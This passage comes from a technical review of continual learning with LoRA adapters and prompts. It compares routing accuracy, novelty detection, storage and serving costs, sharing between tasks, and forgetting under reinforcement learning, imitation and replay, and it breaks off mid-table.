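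PureLoRA's score can also improve without any change in how it ranks the adapters. Raising τ from 28 to 80, which sharpens the blend, kept the ranking the same but raised the score from 54.6 to 56.3. That gain is slightly larger than the one from PureLoRA's best replacement router, though Yi and colleagues seem to have chosen τ using the test results.

The effect of choosing the wrong adapter is easier to estimate when the system loads only one. In that setting, PureLoRA chose correctly 83% of the time, averaged over tasks, and scored 54.3, compared with 60.0 under oracle routing. Errors on 17% of inputs lowered the score by 5.8 points, so each error lowered the score on that input by about 34 points on average.

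The effect of using the wrong adapter varies widely between tasks. Yi and colleagues took six mistakes that PureLoRA often makes in choosing an adapter, and used the wrong adapter for the whole task in each case. Scores fell by an average of 12.5 points compared with the usual blend. The largest drop was 45.1 points, when the first set of ImageNet classes was given the second set's adapter, which had been trained on 200 different classes. But scores on GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, rose by 2.1 points with the adapter for VQAv2, which covers the same kind of photographs.

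Much of the benefit of better routing on FLEX comes from the five ImageNet tasks. They supplied nearly half of DISCO's 4.6-point gain and, with a different base model, InternVL, about four-fifths of the gap between PureLoRA and oracle routing. But these tasks divide one dataset artificially, and a developer would be unlikely to use five adapters for what is really one task.

### Better coverage without better classification

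Heidari and colleagues found an even weaker link between routing and accuracy. ContLoRA blends the three adapters its router ranks highest, so the researchers measured coverage, the share of inputs for which the right adapter is among those three. They compared the shared-covariance router with one that fits a separate mixture of clusters to each task, keeping the adapters and classifier the same.

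| Benchmark | Coverage, separate mixtures | Coverage, shared covariance | Change in accuracy | Accuracy, shared covariance | Accuracy, oracle routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 93.5% | 96.2% | −0.15 | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 65.7% | 83.5% | +0.60 | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| CUB-200, 10 tasks | 92.4% | 98.1% | 0.00 | 87.0% | 89.8% |

ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and CUB-200 contains photographs of birds. On ImageNet-R, coverage rose by almost 18 points, but accuracy rose by less than one point. This may be partly because each of the three adapters gets only a third of the weight, so including the right one helps less than loading it alone would.

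The accuracy gap to oracle routing is still large on two of the benchmarks, but better routing might not close it. The oracle loads one adapter at full strength, so the gap includes the effects of both blending and wrong choices. Loading only the top-ranked adapter lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on ImageNet-R, where the router ranked the right adapter first for 70% of images, and raised it by 1.1 points on CUB-200, where it did so for 90%. Blending seems to improve accuracy when the router is often wrong and reduce it slightly when the router is usually right.

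These single-adapter results also show how much accuracy falls when the wrong adapter is chosen. On ImageNet-R, wrong choices on 30% of images lowered overall accuracy by 15 points compared with the oracle, which is a drop of about 50 points on the affected images. On CUB-200, wrong choices on 10% of images lowered it by 1.7 points, or about 17 points on the affected images. The drop is probably smaller there because an adapter trained on some birds is still useful for others.

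### Choosing one adapter for a whole batch

Le and colleagues report much higher routing accuracy for PROTEUS, but only when the images in a single-task batch vote on one adapter.

| Benchmark | One image at a time | By batch vote | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | 99.1% | 8 |
| ImageNet-R | 66.5% | 98.3% | 32 |
| ImageNet-A | 43.3% | 87.4% | 24 |

The result in the last row goes beyond what their theory guarantees. Voting worked on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, even though only 43% of the votes were correct. The right adapter needs more votes than any other adapter, not a majority, and the wrong votes were presumably scattered among the nine others.

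To measure what retrieval contributes, Le and colleagues switched it off and always used the newest adapter. Accuracy fell by 18 to 34 percentage points on their six benchmarks, for instance from 82.7% to 57.1% on ImageNet-R. This baseline has one advantage over using the newest of several fully separate adapters, because each PROTEUS adapter reuses parts of the earlier ones.

That reuse can damage routing. A new adapter combines its own low-rank directions with those of older adapters, and a penalty keeps most of the borrowed ones close to zero. Without the penalty, retrieval on ImageNet-R fell from 98.3% to 42.0% and final accuracy from 82.7% to 30.5%. Le and colleagues suggest that unrestricted borrowing made the adapters too similar to tell apart. With no borrowing, retrieval was 87.1% and accuracy 79.0%, so limited borrowing improved both. Replacing the density model with plain cluster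 centres lowered retrieval by up to 24 points and accuracy by up to 10.

Perfect retrieval does not make up for weak modules. On five very different image datasets, three methods that retrieve soft prompts instead of adapters picked the right prompt for every batch, but their final accuracies were only 25.4%, 28.2% and 49.7%. PROTEUS chose correctly for 99.6% of the batches and reached a final accuracy of 54.0%.

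### Inputs that fit several categories or none

All these tests assign one correct adapter to each input. Yi and colleagues defend this strict rule because counting a related adapter as correct would conceal real losses, as with the ImageNet sets. But the rule also counts sending a GQA question to the VQAv2 adapter as an error, even though doing so improves the answers on average. Most of PureLoRA's mistakes were similar confusions between related datasets. A soft blend of adapters handles such inputs better than a single choice, which probably explains why the sharpened blend beat loading only the top adapter by two points. None of the tests includes inputs that, like the kidney graph, need two different skills at once.

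A router that picks the highest score, or makes its weights add up to 1, always selects an adapter, even for an input that fits none of the categories. GainLoRA's gates are independent, so in principle they could all stay nearly closed and the output would come almost entirely from the base model, but Liang and Li did not test this. Other routers need a separate check to detect inputs that fit no category.

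Heidari and colleagues tested several checks for novel inputs, treating 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and 160 of the 200 ImageNet-R classes as known and the rest as novel. The obvious check, which calls an input novel if the density model's highest log-likelihood is low, works poorly because some images get low likelihoods under every task for reasons unrelated to novelty.

They therefore subtract the average log-likelihood of the competing tasks. Suppose a familiar but odd photograph has a log-likelihood of −90 under its own task and an average of −100 under the others, while a novel image has −80 under its best-matching task and an average of −81 under the others. The raw scores make the novel image look more familiar. After subtraction, the photograph scores 10 and the novel image scores 1, which is the right order. The subtraction never changes which adapter ranks first for a given input.

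The table compares this with two established checks. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares how far an input is from the nearest known class with how far it is from the data as a whole. Energy combines the outputs of a classifier trained on the known classes. "Ranking" is the chance that a random known image is rated more familiar than a random novel one, so guessing gives 50%. "Novel accepted" is the share of novel images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones.

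| Check | CIFAR-100, ranking | CIFAR-100, novel accepted | ImageNet-R, ranking | ImageNet-R, novel accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest log-likelihood | 75.6% | 73.8% | 60.5% | 90.9% |
| Minus competitors' average | 85.7% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 89.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 88.7% | 55.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 89.5% | 53.1% | 74.3% | 88.4% |

Even the best check accepted more than half of the novel images on CIFAR-100 and about 80% on ImageNet-R. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more inputs that an adapter could have handled. The held-out classes came from the same datasets as the known ones, which makes them hard to detect. A legal question put to a medical system should be easier to detect than a new kind of bird put to a system trained on other birds, but these experiments did not include such distant inputs.

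## What separation costs in storage, computation and shared learning

Every frozen adapter takes up storage for as long as the system needs it, so total storage grows with the number of categories. A LoRA adapter of rank r needs r(d + k) weights for each matrix with d rows and k columns. In a model with 128 adapted matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, such as four in each of 32 layers, a rank-16 adapter needs 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 weights per matrix, or 16.8 million in total. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 34 MB.

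A hundred categories then take 3.4 GB, about a fifth of the 16 GB needed for a base model with 8 billion weights. Rank 16 is a realistic choice, since Kliukovkin's *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) found it to be the median among 7,051 public LoRA adapters. But storage is proportional to rank, and MR-LoRA, which did well on multimodal tasks, used rank 128, which would take eight times as much storage on the same base model.

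For text, a replay buffer is usually smaller than the rank-16 adapter. A thousand examples of 5 kilobytes each take 5 MB per category. A thousand images of 100 kilobytes each take 100 MB, three times as much as the adapter.

| Stored for 100 categories | Size |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer, 1,000 texts per category | 0.5 GB |
| Rank-16 adapters | 3.4 GB |
| Replay buffer, 1,000 images per category | 10 GB |
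| Rank-128 adapters | 27 GB |
| For comparison, the base model | 16 GB |

Replay requires more computation in training than separate adapters do. Suppose each new category has 10,000 examples, and training on it also replays 1,000 from every earlier category. Over 100 categories, the model trains on 1 million new examples and 4.95 million old ones, whereas separate adapters train only on the 1 million new ones. Developers can cap replay at, say, 10% of the new data, but by the hundredth category that leaves only about ten examples from each old category.

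### Compact adapters and the limits of rank

Adapters can be far smaller if they share their long factors. Latent-LoRA, for example, trains only an r × r matrix between frozen factors. At rank 16, that is 256 weights per matrix, or 66 kilobytes for all 128 matrices. Adapters for a hundred categories take 6.6 MB, plus 34 MB for one copy of the shared factors. The total is about 40 MB, roughly one-eightieth of the 3.4 GB that ordinary adapters take.

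Rank limits what an adapter can learn, because BA can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions. Suppose the ideal update for a task has four such directions, with strengths (singular values) of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best rank-2 adapter keeps the first two and leaves a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5, out of a total of 30. The best rank-1 adapter leaves 14. The effect on accuracy can be much smaller. MR-LoRA lost only two points on its domain tasks when its rank fell from 128 to 8. Raising the rank of separate adapters takes more storage and may cause overfitting, but it can't increase forgetting, as it can with a shared adapter.

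Fixing the directions in advance adds a further limit. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning*, work out what happens when A stays fixed and one gradient step trains B. For an input x, the layer's output y changes by

−η ‖Ax‖² (∂L/∂y),

where η is the step size and L is the loss. If A reads only the first of two input numbers, the input (3, 4) produces a change 9/25 as large as it would if A read both. The input (0, 1) produces no change at all, however large its loss.

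More data does not remove this limit. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for learning a new task when its update is restricted to fixed directions. Some terms in the bound shrink as the task's dataset grows, but the term for the part of the ideal update outside those directions does not.

Share keeps one set of directions for all tasks and stores only a few coefficients for each. It revises the directions as tasks arrive and recalculates the old coefficients to match. On six GLUE tasks, using a language model with 125 million weights, Share took 0.29 MB and had an average score of 78.7, compared with 81.6 MB and 83.4 for separate adapters.

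Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from paraphrase detection, where the separate adapter scored 86.8 and Share scored 68.4, about what a model gets by always answering "paraphrase". Share had learned this task second, when its directions came mostly from a single task about grammar. Kaushik and colleagues later retrained the coefficients on the old data, which raised the score to 87.0 and the average to 83.4. The final directions were therefore good enough for the task, but Share needed the old data to use them.

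### Reusing the first task's directions

*CoRe-MoE* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains three ordinary LoRA experts on the first task, extracts their main input and output directions using singular value decomposition, and keeps those directions fixed. For each later task, it trains only small matrices between those directions, and a small router specific to that task blends its experts. At test time, a nearest-average router chooses the task.

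Each later task requires training about 0.6 million weights, compared with about 60 million for ordinary LoRA. The table gives final averages on the six UCIT tasks with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Version | Final average score |
|---|---|
| Full separate experts, rank 16 | 73.2 |
| Compact experts (CoRe-MoE) | 71.2 |
| Full experts in the last layer only, similar budget | 70.6 |
| Compact experts, random directions | 67.0 |
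| Compact experts, one router for all tasks | 54.6 |

The compact version scores two points lower but trains a hundredth as many weights, which seems worthwhile. But it scores only 0.6 points higher than full experts in the last layer, so simpler methods may achieve much of the same reduction. The loss in learning is also uneven. On questions about icons, CoRe-MoE scored 65.7, while a sequentially trained LoRA adapter scored 75.5 just after training on them.

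Random directions seem to lower the score mainly because the router also receives its input through them. When Liu and colleagues gave the router the full input, random directions scored 71.1 and learned ones 71.5. They warn that an unrepresentative first task could make the learned directions unsuitable for later tasks. The average score stayed between 69.7 and 71.2 across the four task orders they tried, each with a different first task.

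### The cost of running many adapters

Merging an adapter into the base weights avoids any slowdown, but serving several categories this way requires either a full copy of the model for each or time to merge and unmerge adapters. Most multi-adapter systems therefore keep the adapters separate and compute BAx alongside Wx. At rank 16 on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this adds 0.8% to the multiplications for each adapter used. A system that blended 34 adapters, as DISCO does on FLEX, would therefore need 27% more multiplications in every adapted matrix. Latent-LoRA largely avoids this by blending its small matrices first and applying the result once.

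The measured slowdown can be much larger than this arithmetic suggests. Requests in a batch can share one multiplication by W, but requests for different adapters cannot share the multiplication by BA (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. With the batch fixed at 256 requests, raising the number of distinct adapters from 8 to 128 increased the time per generated token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on Mistral-7B.

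Part of this slowdown is avoidable. For each adapter, vLLM schedules enough processor work to handle the whole batch. With blocks of 16 requests, an adapter that serves ten requests needs one block but gets 16. In a test with 128 adapters, sizing the work to the busiest adapter instead cut the time spent on adapters by 28%.

LoRazor also switches off a request's adapter partway through the answer and lets the base model finish. Together, the two changes raised throughput by up to three times and reduced accuracy by 1.8 points on average. On medical questions with the Llama model, switching off the adapter after one generated token skipped 92% of its work and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, but early switching reduced accuracy more on school maths and science questions. Switching off early loses some of the adapter's benefit but causes no forgetting.

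Changing adapters during a conversation also adds computation. Language models keep a cache of intermediate results for the text they have already processed, and Kliukovkin notes that one adapter generally can't use a cache computed with another. If the hospital's system read a chart with one adapter and then switched to the medical one, it would have to process the whole conversation again. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes long waits for the first token when a system calls an adapter late in a conversation, and tests a kind of adapter that can reuse the existing cache.

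Adapters also need loading if they don't all fit in the processor's memory. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports an average loading time of 4.4 seconds at an image-generation service. Requests with one adapter took 39.2 seconds, compared with 23.6 for those without, so loading explains less than a third of the difference. Merging adapters into the model, as the service does, also takes time, and people who use adapters may request more demanding images.

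Large collections of adapters are still practical to serve. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 adapters for Mistral-7B from one graphics processor, and *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that can serve thousands from one machine. With several machines, throughput also depends on which adapters share a machine. In tests with 50 to 200 adapters of mixed rank, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports up to twice S-LoRA's throughput from grouping adapters by rank and demand.

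It is hard to tell which serving system is best. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 of them and found reported gains over "vLLM" of anywhere from a few percent to 57.9 times, but "vLLM" referred to at least five different set-ups, including one with no adapters at all. Among the systems that stated a number, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten papers reported any run with 1,000 or more.

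The router also adds computation, and the amount depends on its input. Latent-LoRA averages token embeddings, which takes almost no time. MR-LoRA has to run the multimodal model twice, once to choose an adapter and once to answer.

### Learning that separate adapters miss

Freezing an adapter makes backward transfer zero, so later training can neither degrade nor improve it. If a hospital trains a cardiology adapter on a small dataset and an oncology adapter on a much larger one a year later, the cardiology adapter gains nothing from the oncology notes.

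Forward transfer is possible if the new adapter starts as a copy of an old one or uses old adapters while it trains. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SAPT*, take the second approach. They give each adapter a key vector k_i, and a small network turns each input into a query vector q. The model then uses a blend of all the adapters so far, with weights

a_i = e^(q · k_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(q · k_j / τ),

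where τ controls how even the blend is. Training on a new task changes only the new adapter, its key and the query network. The same calculation sets the blend at test time, so the model uses the adapters in the combination it trained with.

The query network trains on every task and can therefore forget. To prevent this, SAPT generates imitations of old inputs and penalises changes in how it blends adapters for them. Without this protection, the final average score on SuperNI fell from 51.5 to 11.1.

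Zhao and colleagues also trained each adapter only on its own task and used a selector to choose one at test time. Forward transfer in this table is the score on a task just after learning it minus the score from training on that task alone.

| Version (T5-Large) | SuperNI score | SuperNI forward transfer | Long Sequence score | Long Sequence forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPT | 51.5 | +1.9 | 82.0 | +1.9 |
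| Separate adapters, one selected | 44.4 | −3.0 | 67.8 | −8.6 |

The paper attributes the drop especially to lost transfer, but its own figures suggest that selection errors matter more. A separate adapter is trained on one task alone, so with perfect selection its forward transfer should be about zero. The negative values must therefore come mainly from choosing the wrong adapter. By this estimate, sharing accounts for about two points of the gap on each benchmark, and selection errors account for most of the rest, which is five points on SuperNI and 12 on Long Sequence.

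Sharing may help more with unfamiliar tasks. On 15 tasks outside the training sequence, SAPT averaged 28.7, compared with 19.7 for O-LoRA and 7.0 for the untrained model. The test did not include separate adapters with a selector.

### Sharing some layers and separating others

*Sparse Adapter Fusion for Continual Learning in NLP* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for sharing adapters between tasks. For each layer, a short search chooses a new adapter, an old one or none, with a mild bias against new ones. A shared adapter is trained on the new data and on generated examples of the old tasks that use it. An extra "layer-wise" loss pushes adapters in neighbouring layers to produce different outputs.

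The experiments mainly used GPT-2, a small, old language model, on one sequence of similar dialogue tasks and one of more varied tasks.

| Method | Trained weights | Similar tasks | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per task | 25.1 million | 44.03 | 50.82 |
| Sparse fusion, no layer-wise loss | 16.1 million | 43.49 | 50.85 |
| Sparse fusion | about 15 million | 44.55 | 51.38 |
| SAPT | 55.4 million | 42.52 | 40.09 |
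| All tasks at once | – | 47.69 | 54.19 |

The full method scored slightly higher than separate adapters with 40% fewer weights, and learning later tasks slightly improved results on earlier ones (backward transfer was about +0.6). Without the layer-wise loss, it did no better than separate adapters on varied tasks and slightly worse on similar ones. That loss compares layers within one task, so it could presumably improve separate adapters as well. Saving storage is therefore a stronger reason for this kind of sharing than higher scores.

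Training on all tasks at once beat separate adapters by more than three points in both sequences, which suggests that more transfer between tasks is possible. More replay recovered some of it. In one order of the similar tasks, raising the amount of generated data from 20% to 80% of the amount of new data increased the score from 44.2 to 45.3.

SAPT did worse than separate adapters in this comparison, especially on varied tasks, although it beat them easily in its own paper. The difference may come from how the adapters were selected. The separate adapters scored exactly the same here in every task order, which suggests that they were always selected using the right task label.

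### Shared prompts against separate prompts

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, make the most direct case against isolation. They use soft prompts with a frozen image model and argue that giving each task a fixed set of prompts prevents related tasks from helping each other. Their method, Hash, shares one pool of about 15 prompts across all tasks and blends two prompts for each input.

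Two rules protect the prompts that earlier tasks used most. One lowers their selection scores so that new tasks spread their training across the rest of the pool. The other shrinks updates to the heavily used prompts to a tenth of their normal size. The table shows final accuracy on ten-task versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, without task labels at test time.

| Method | Prompts | Split CIFAR-100 | Split ImageNet-R |
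|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | Shared | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| CODA-Prompt | Shared | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| OVOR | Shared | 86.0% | 76.1% |
| CPG | Shared | 90.6% | 78.6% |
| DualPrompt | Separate | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| CPrompt | Separate | 87.8% | 77.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | Separate | 92.6% | 75.1% |
| NoRGa | Separate | 94.5% | 75.4% |
| Hash, no protection | Shared | 88.6% | 77.0% |
| Hash | Shared | 95.0% | 79.0% |

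Hash beat the best method with separate prompts by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on ImageNet-R. The CIFAR-100 lead is small for an average of three runs, since Hash's results had a standard deviation of 0.3. The ImageNet-R lead is more convincing, although the paper gives the accuracy without protection on that dataset as 77.0% in one place and 75.9% in another.

The older shared methods mostly did worse than the best separate ones. The exception, CPG, beat every separate method on ImageNet-R. CPG also restricts how later training can change its prompts. On CIFAR-100, removing Hash's protection lowered its score by 6.5 points and left it well behind HiDe-Prompt and NoRGa. So the study shows that a carefully protected pool can match or beat separate prompts, but it gives no reason to expect the same of ordinary sharing.

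Hash also keeps some of the separation that Li and colleagues argue against, since each task has its own router and a task predictor chooses which router to use. They interpret the protection as a form of regularisation, so Hash combines isolation with regularisation. Some methods classed as separate also share weights. DualPrompt, for example, has one set of prompts for all tasks and another for each task. The results come from image classification with prompts, and large language models with LoRA adapters may behave differently.

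Sharing also worked when tasks had little in common, with Hash leading by one point on a sequence of five very different image datasets, including clothes, house numbers and handwritten digits. With 20 tasks instead of ten, it led by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet-R.

### Shared and private directions in one update

LoDA, a method by He and colleagues, splits each task's update into a shared part and a private part. The shared part acts on input directions that are strong across old and new tasks combined, while the private part acts on those with the highest ratio of new-task strength to old-task strength. Earlier methods chose directions in which old inputs are weak, but new inputs may be weak there too, and then the adapter learns little.

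After training, LoDA merges both parts into the base weights. It first scales each direction of the shared part by

γ = λE_new / (λE_new + E_old),

where E_new and E_old measure how strongly the new and old inputs use that direction, and λ is 3 by default. If E_new is 1 and E_old is 3, the update keeps half its size. If E_old grows to 9 as tasks accumulate, a similar update keeps only a quarter, so the shared part becomes harder to change.

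On ten-task ImageNet-R, a single ordinary LoRA update per task reached a final accuracy of 72.1%. The shared and private parts each reached 79.2% alone and 81.1% together. Either part alone therefore gives most of the gain, and combining them adds about two points. On a 20-task version, the combination again added two points.

Merging keeps the running model the same size but, like JumpLoRA, does not guarantee isolation. LoDA must also store a table for each adapted layer, recording how inputs from earlier tasks vary. Each table has a fixed size, but in a language model with 4,096 numbers per layer input, it would hold 16.8 million entries, as many as the entire rank-16 adapter in the storage calculation.

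Fa, Duan and colleagues, in *Decomposing and Composing*, also merge after each task. They treat one LoRA adapter as a pool of rank-1 pieces, train the pieces most relevant to each batch, and merge only the most used ones. On a sequence of 11 image datasets, the method trained 19 MB of weights, compared with 571 MB for a baseline that adds modules for every task. The model used for inference doesn't grow, but training still requires a saved copy of each old task's LoRA weights to steer new updates away from them.

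## Experiments in which a shared model forgets little

Separate adapters use extra storage and lose sharing between tasks, so they are worthwhile only if a shared model would forget. In several recent experiments, one set of weights learned a sequence of tasks and retained nearly all of them. Some of these models were trained with replay of old data or imitations of it, and one had no protection against forgetting.

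### Robots that learn by trial and error

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained one with 7 billion parameters on simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. They used reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task and training makes the actions of successful attempts more likely. A success earns a reward R of 1 and a failure 0. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares eight attempts at a time and weights each one by

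(R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

The table shows results for a single LoRA adapter trained on five tasks in turn, with nothing to prevent forgetting. It gives final success rates on three sets of tasks, along with forgetting and success on unseen tasks, both averaged over the sets.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon | Forgetting | Unseen tasks |
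|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning, one adapter | 81.2% | 93.2% | 89.8% | −0.4 | 56.4% |
| One adapter per task | 79.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 0.0 | 51.5% |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 1.6 | 53.0% |
| EWC | 66.1% | 82.6% | 86.6% | 0.5 | 54.8% |
| All tasks at once | 85.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% | – | 54.7% |

The shared adapter beat separate adapters by only 0.8 to 1.6 points on the trained tasks. Its lead was larger on unseen tasks, where the system with separate adapters switched them all off and so scored the same as the base model. There was almost no forgetting for EWC to prevent, so its penalty mostly hindered learning.

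Forgetting also stayed below two points when Hu and colleagues changed the task order, lighting, camera position, simulator and base model. They also report strong retention over a sequence of 30 tasks. However, the instruction always specified the task, and the base model succeeded on 56% to 83% of attempts before the sequence began. None of the tests used a physical robot.

They then removed one ingredient at a time on the spatial tasks.

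| Version | Final success | Forgetting | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, LoRA, reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised training instead | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| Network of 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

The supervised version imitated recorded demonstrations. Its figures imply an average success rate above 90% just after training on each of the first four tasks, but it then lost almost all of that. The small network's forgetting looks mild only because it learned so little. It began at 66.8% and ended at 13.1%. That comparison also changes size, pretraining and architecture at once, so it can't show which of them matters.

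The collapse without LoRA is harder to interpret. Low rank does not seem to explain the difference, because an adapter of rank 512 forgot only 0.6 points, although its updates had nearly the same average effective rank as those from full training. Hu and colleagues suggest that full training changes a few layers too drastically. But by their measure its updates were also ten times as large, and Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate as for LoRA. Full training usually needs a lower rate, which might have prevented some of the damage.

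### Pretrained robots that learn by imitation

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used LIBERO in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, but trained by imitation on ten tasks per set. They compared two pretrained 3-billion-parameter models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with small networks whose control policies they trained from scratch. The table gives the points lost on earlier tasks, averaged over three sets, for replay buffers holding different shares of the old data.

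| Model | 20% kept | 2% kept | 0.2% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 74.7 |
| Small diffusion policy | 10.2 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| Small transformer | 26.2 | 46.3 | 71.0 |

The paper's abstract mentions zero forgetting with small buffers, which fits the results for a 20% buffer much better than those for a 2% buffer. On a fourth set, with more varied scenes and goals, GR00T lost 52.5 points with a 2% buffer.

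On the two sets where the researchers tested the pretrained models without replay, sequential fine-tuning lost 56 to 76 points and EWC lost 54 to 77, so pretraining alone does not prevent forgetting. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, supervised training lost a similar amount on the same benchmark, while reinforcement learning lost almost nothing. The training signal therefore seems to account for much of the difference between the two studies.

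Liu, Kim and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size. With a 20% replay buffer, a Pi0 model trained from scratch forgot no more than the pretrained versions, but it learned less. Its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% to 90% for the pretrained versions. Pretraining reduced forgetting mainly when the buffer was small. Among versions trained from scratch, forgetting fell with size, from 11 points for the smallest to slightly below zero for the largest.

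When the researchers retrained Pi0 on an old task's full data, it regained its peak score in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. The small transformer needed 33% on one set and more than 100% on the other three. Pi0's quick recovery is useful if the old data still exists, but a robot that has to relearn a task before doing it has forgotten it for practical purposes.

### Why learning from a model's own outputs may forget less

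Supervised training raises the probability of the answers in its data, even those the model was very unlikely to give. On-policy reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and reinforces the ones that earn a reward, so it mostly strengthens answers the model already gives fairly often.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The starting model gives them with probabilities of 40%, 1% and 59%. If the demonstrations always use B, supervised training might raise B to 98% and leave 1% each for A and C. Reinforcement learning samples A forty times as often as B at first, so it will probably end with A at 98% instead. Both models are now right 99% of the time, but one has changed much more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change from the starting model π_0 to the new model π:

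KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_0(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It is 4.4 for the model that prefers B and 0.8 for the one that prefers A. Some papers swap π and π_0, which gives 3.8 and 2.0 here.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends on this divergence, measured on the new task, and not on the training algorithm as such. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that their fit between divergence and forgetting had an R² of 0.96. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, supervised training should also cause less forgetting when its examples resemble the model's own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found this effect with examples from a reinforcement-learning run.

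There is a gap in the argument. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states a bound, which it credits to Shenfeld and colleagues, of roughly this form for small updates:

increase in an old task's loss ≤ C × average KL divergence on that task's prompts,

where C is a constant. The bound concerns the old prompts, whereas the reported correlation uses the new task's data. A model could change very little on the new prompts and a lot on the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no account of why a large divergence on the new task should disrupt older knowledge, and they did not test the largest models.

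Other tests have found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. Across the models, methods and datasets of Chen, Razin and colleagues, the correlation was 0.52, so divergence explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, though each correlation rests on only six results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning left more of the internal circuits intact than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from learning less.

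Theory gives some further support. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, for a simple linear classifier, that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because the model also fits their style, which shifts its decisions on old inputs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes the old part, while mixing in 10% old examples keeps it at 10%. Reinforcement learning retains the old behaviour in this analysis, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour, so the result follows partly from the setup.

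A model that learns from its own outputs can still forget. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual maths and coding problems and found that models lost some of their earlier gains within a single reinforcement-learning run. Replay reduced the losses that later training did not reverse. The robot's performance also collapsed when reinforcement learning updated all its weights.

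### Replay without the old data

A language model can also help protect its old skills by generating its own replay data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before each new task and have it write text, starting from nothing but a start marker. The training loss is then

loss on the new task + λ × KL divergence from the frozen copy on the generated text.

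This resembles learning without forgetting, but it preserves the model's outputs on text like the old data rather than on the new task's inputs.

One replay method uses a KL penalty to discourage a model from changing its predictions on replayed text. It eliminated forgetting in a model with 2 million parameters that learned four tasks with three-digit numbers in turn. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured its accuracy on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The penalty almost completely prevented a decline in accuracy, whether the replayed text came from the model or from another model's public training data. But ordinary next-token training on that public data caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest that next-token training forces the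 model to learn an unfamiliar mixture of text, whereas the penalty only discourages changes to its predictions.

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Riemer, Miehling and colleagues reached a different result with public text. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of one task, such as writing headlines or simplifying text. Their "approximate replay" adds one passage of ordinary web text for each training example, to replace the unavailable pretraining data. They also tried a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. The table shows averages over five tasks and four model sizes.

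| Training | General ability lost | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|
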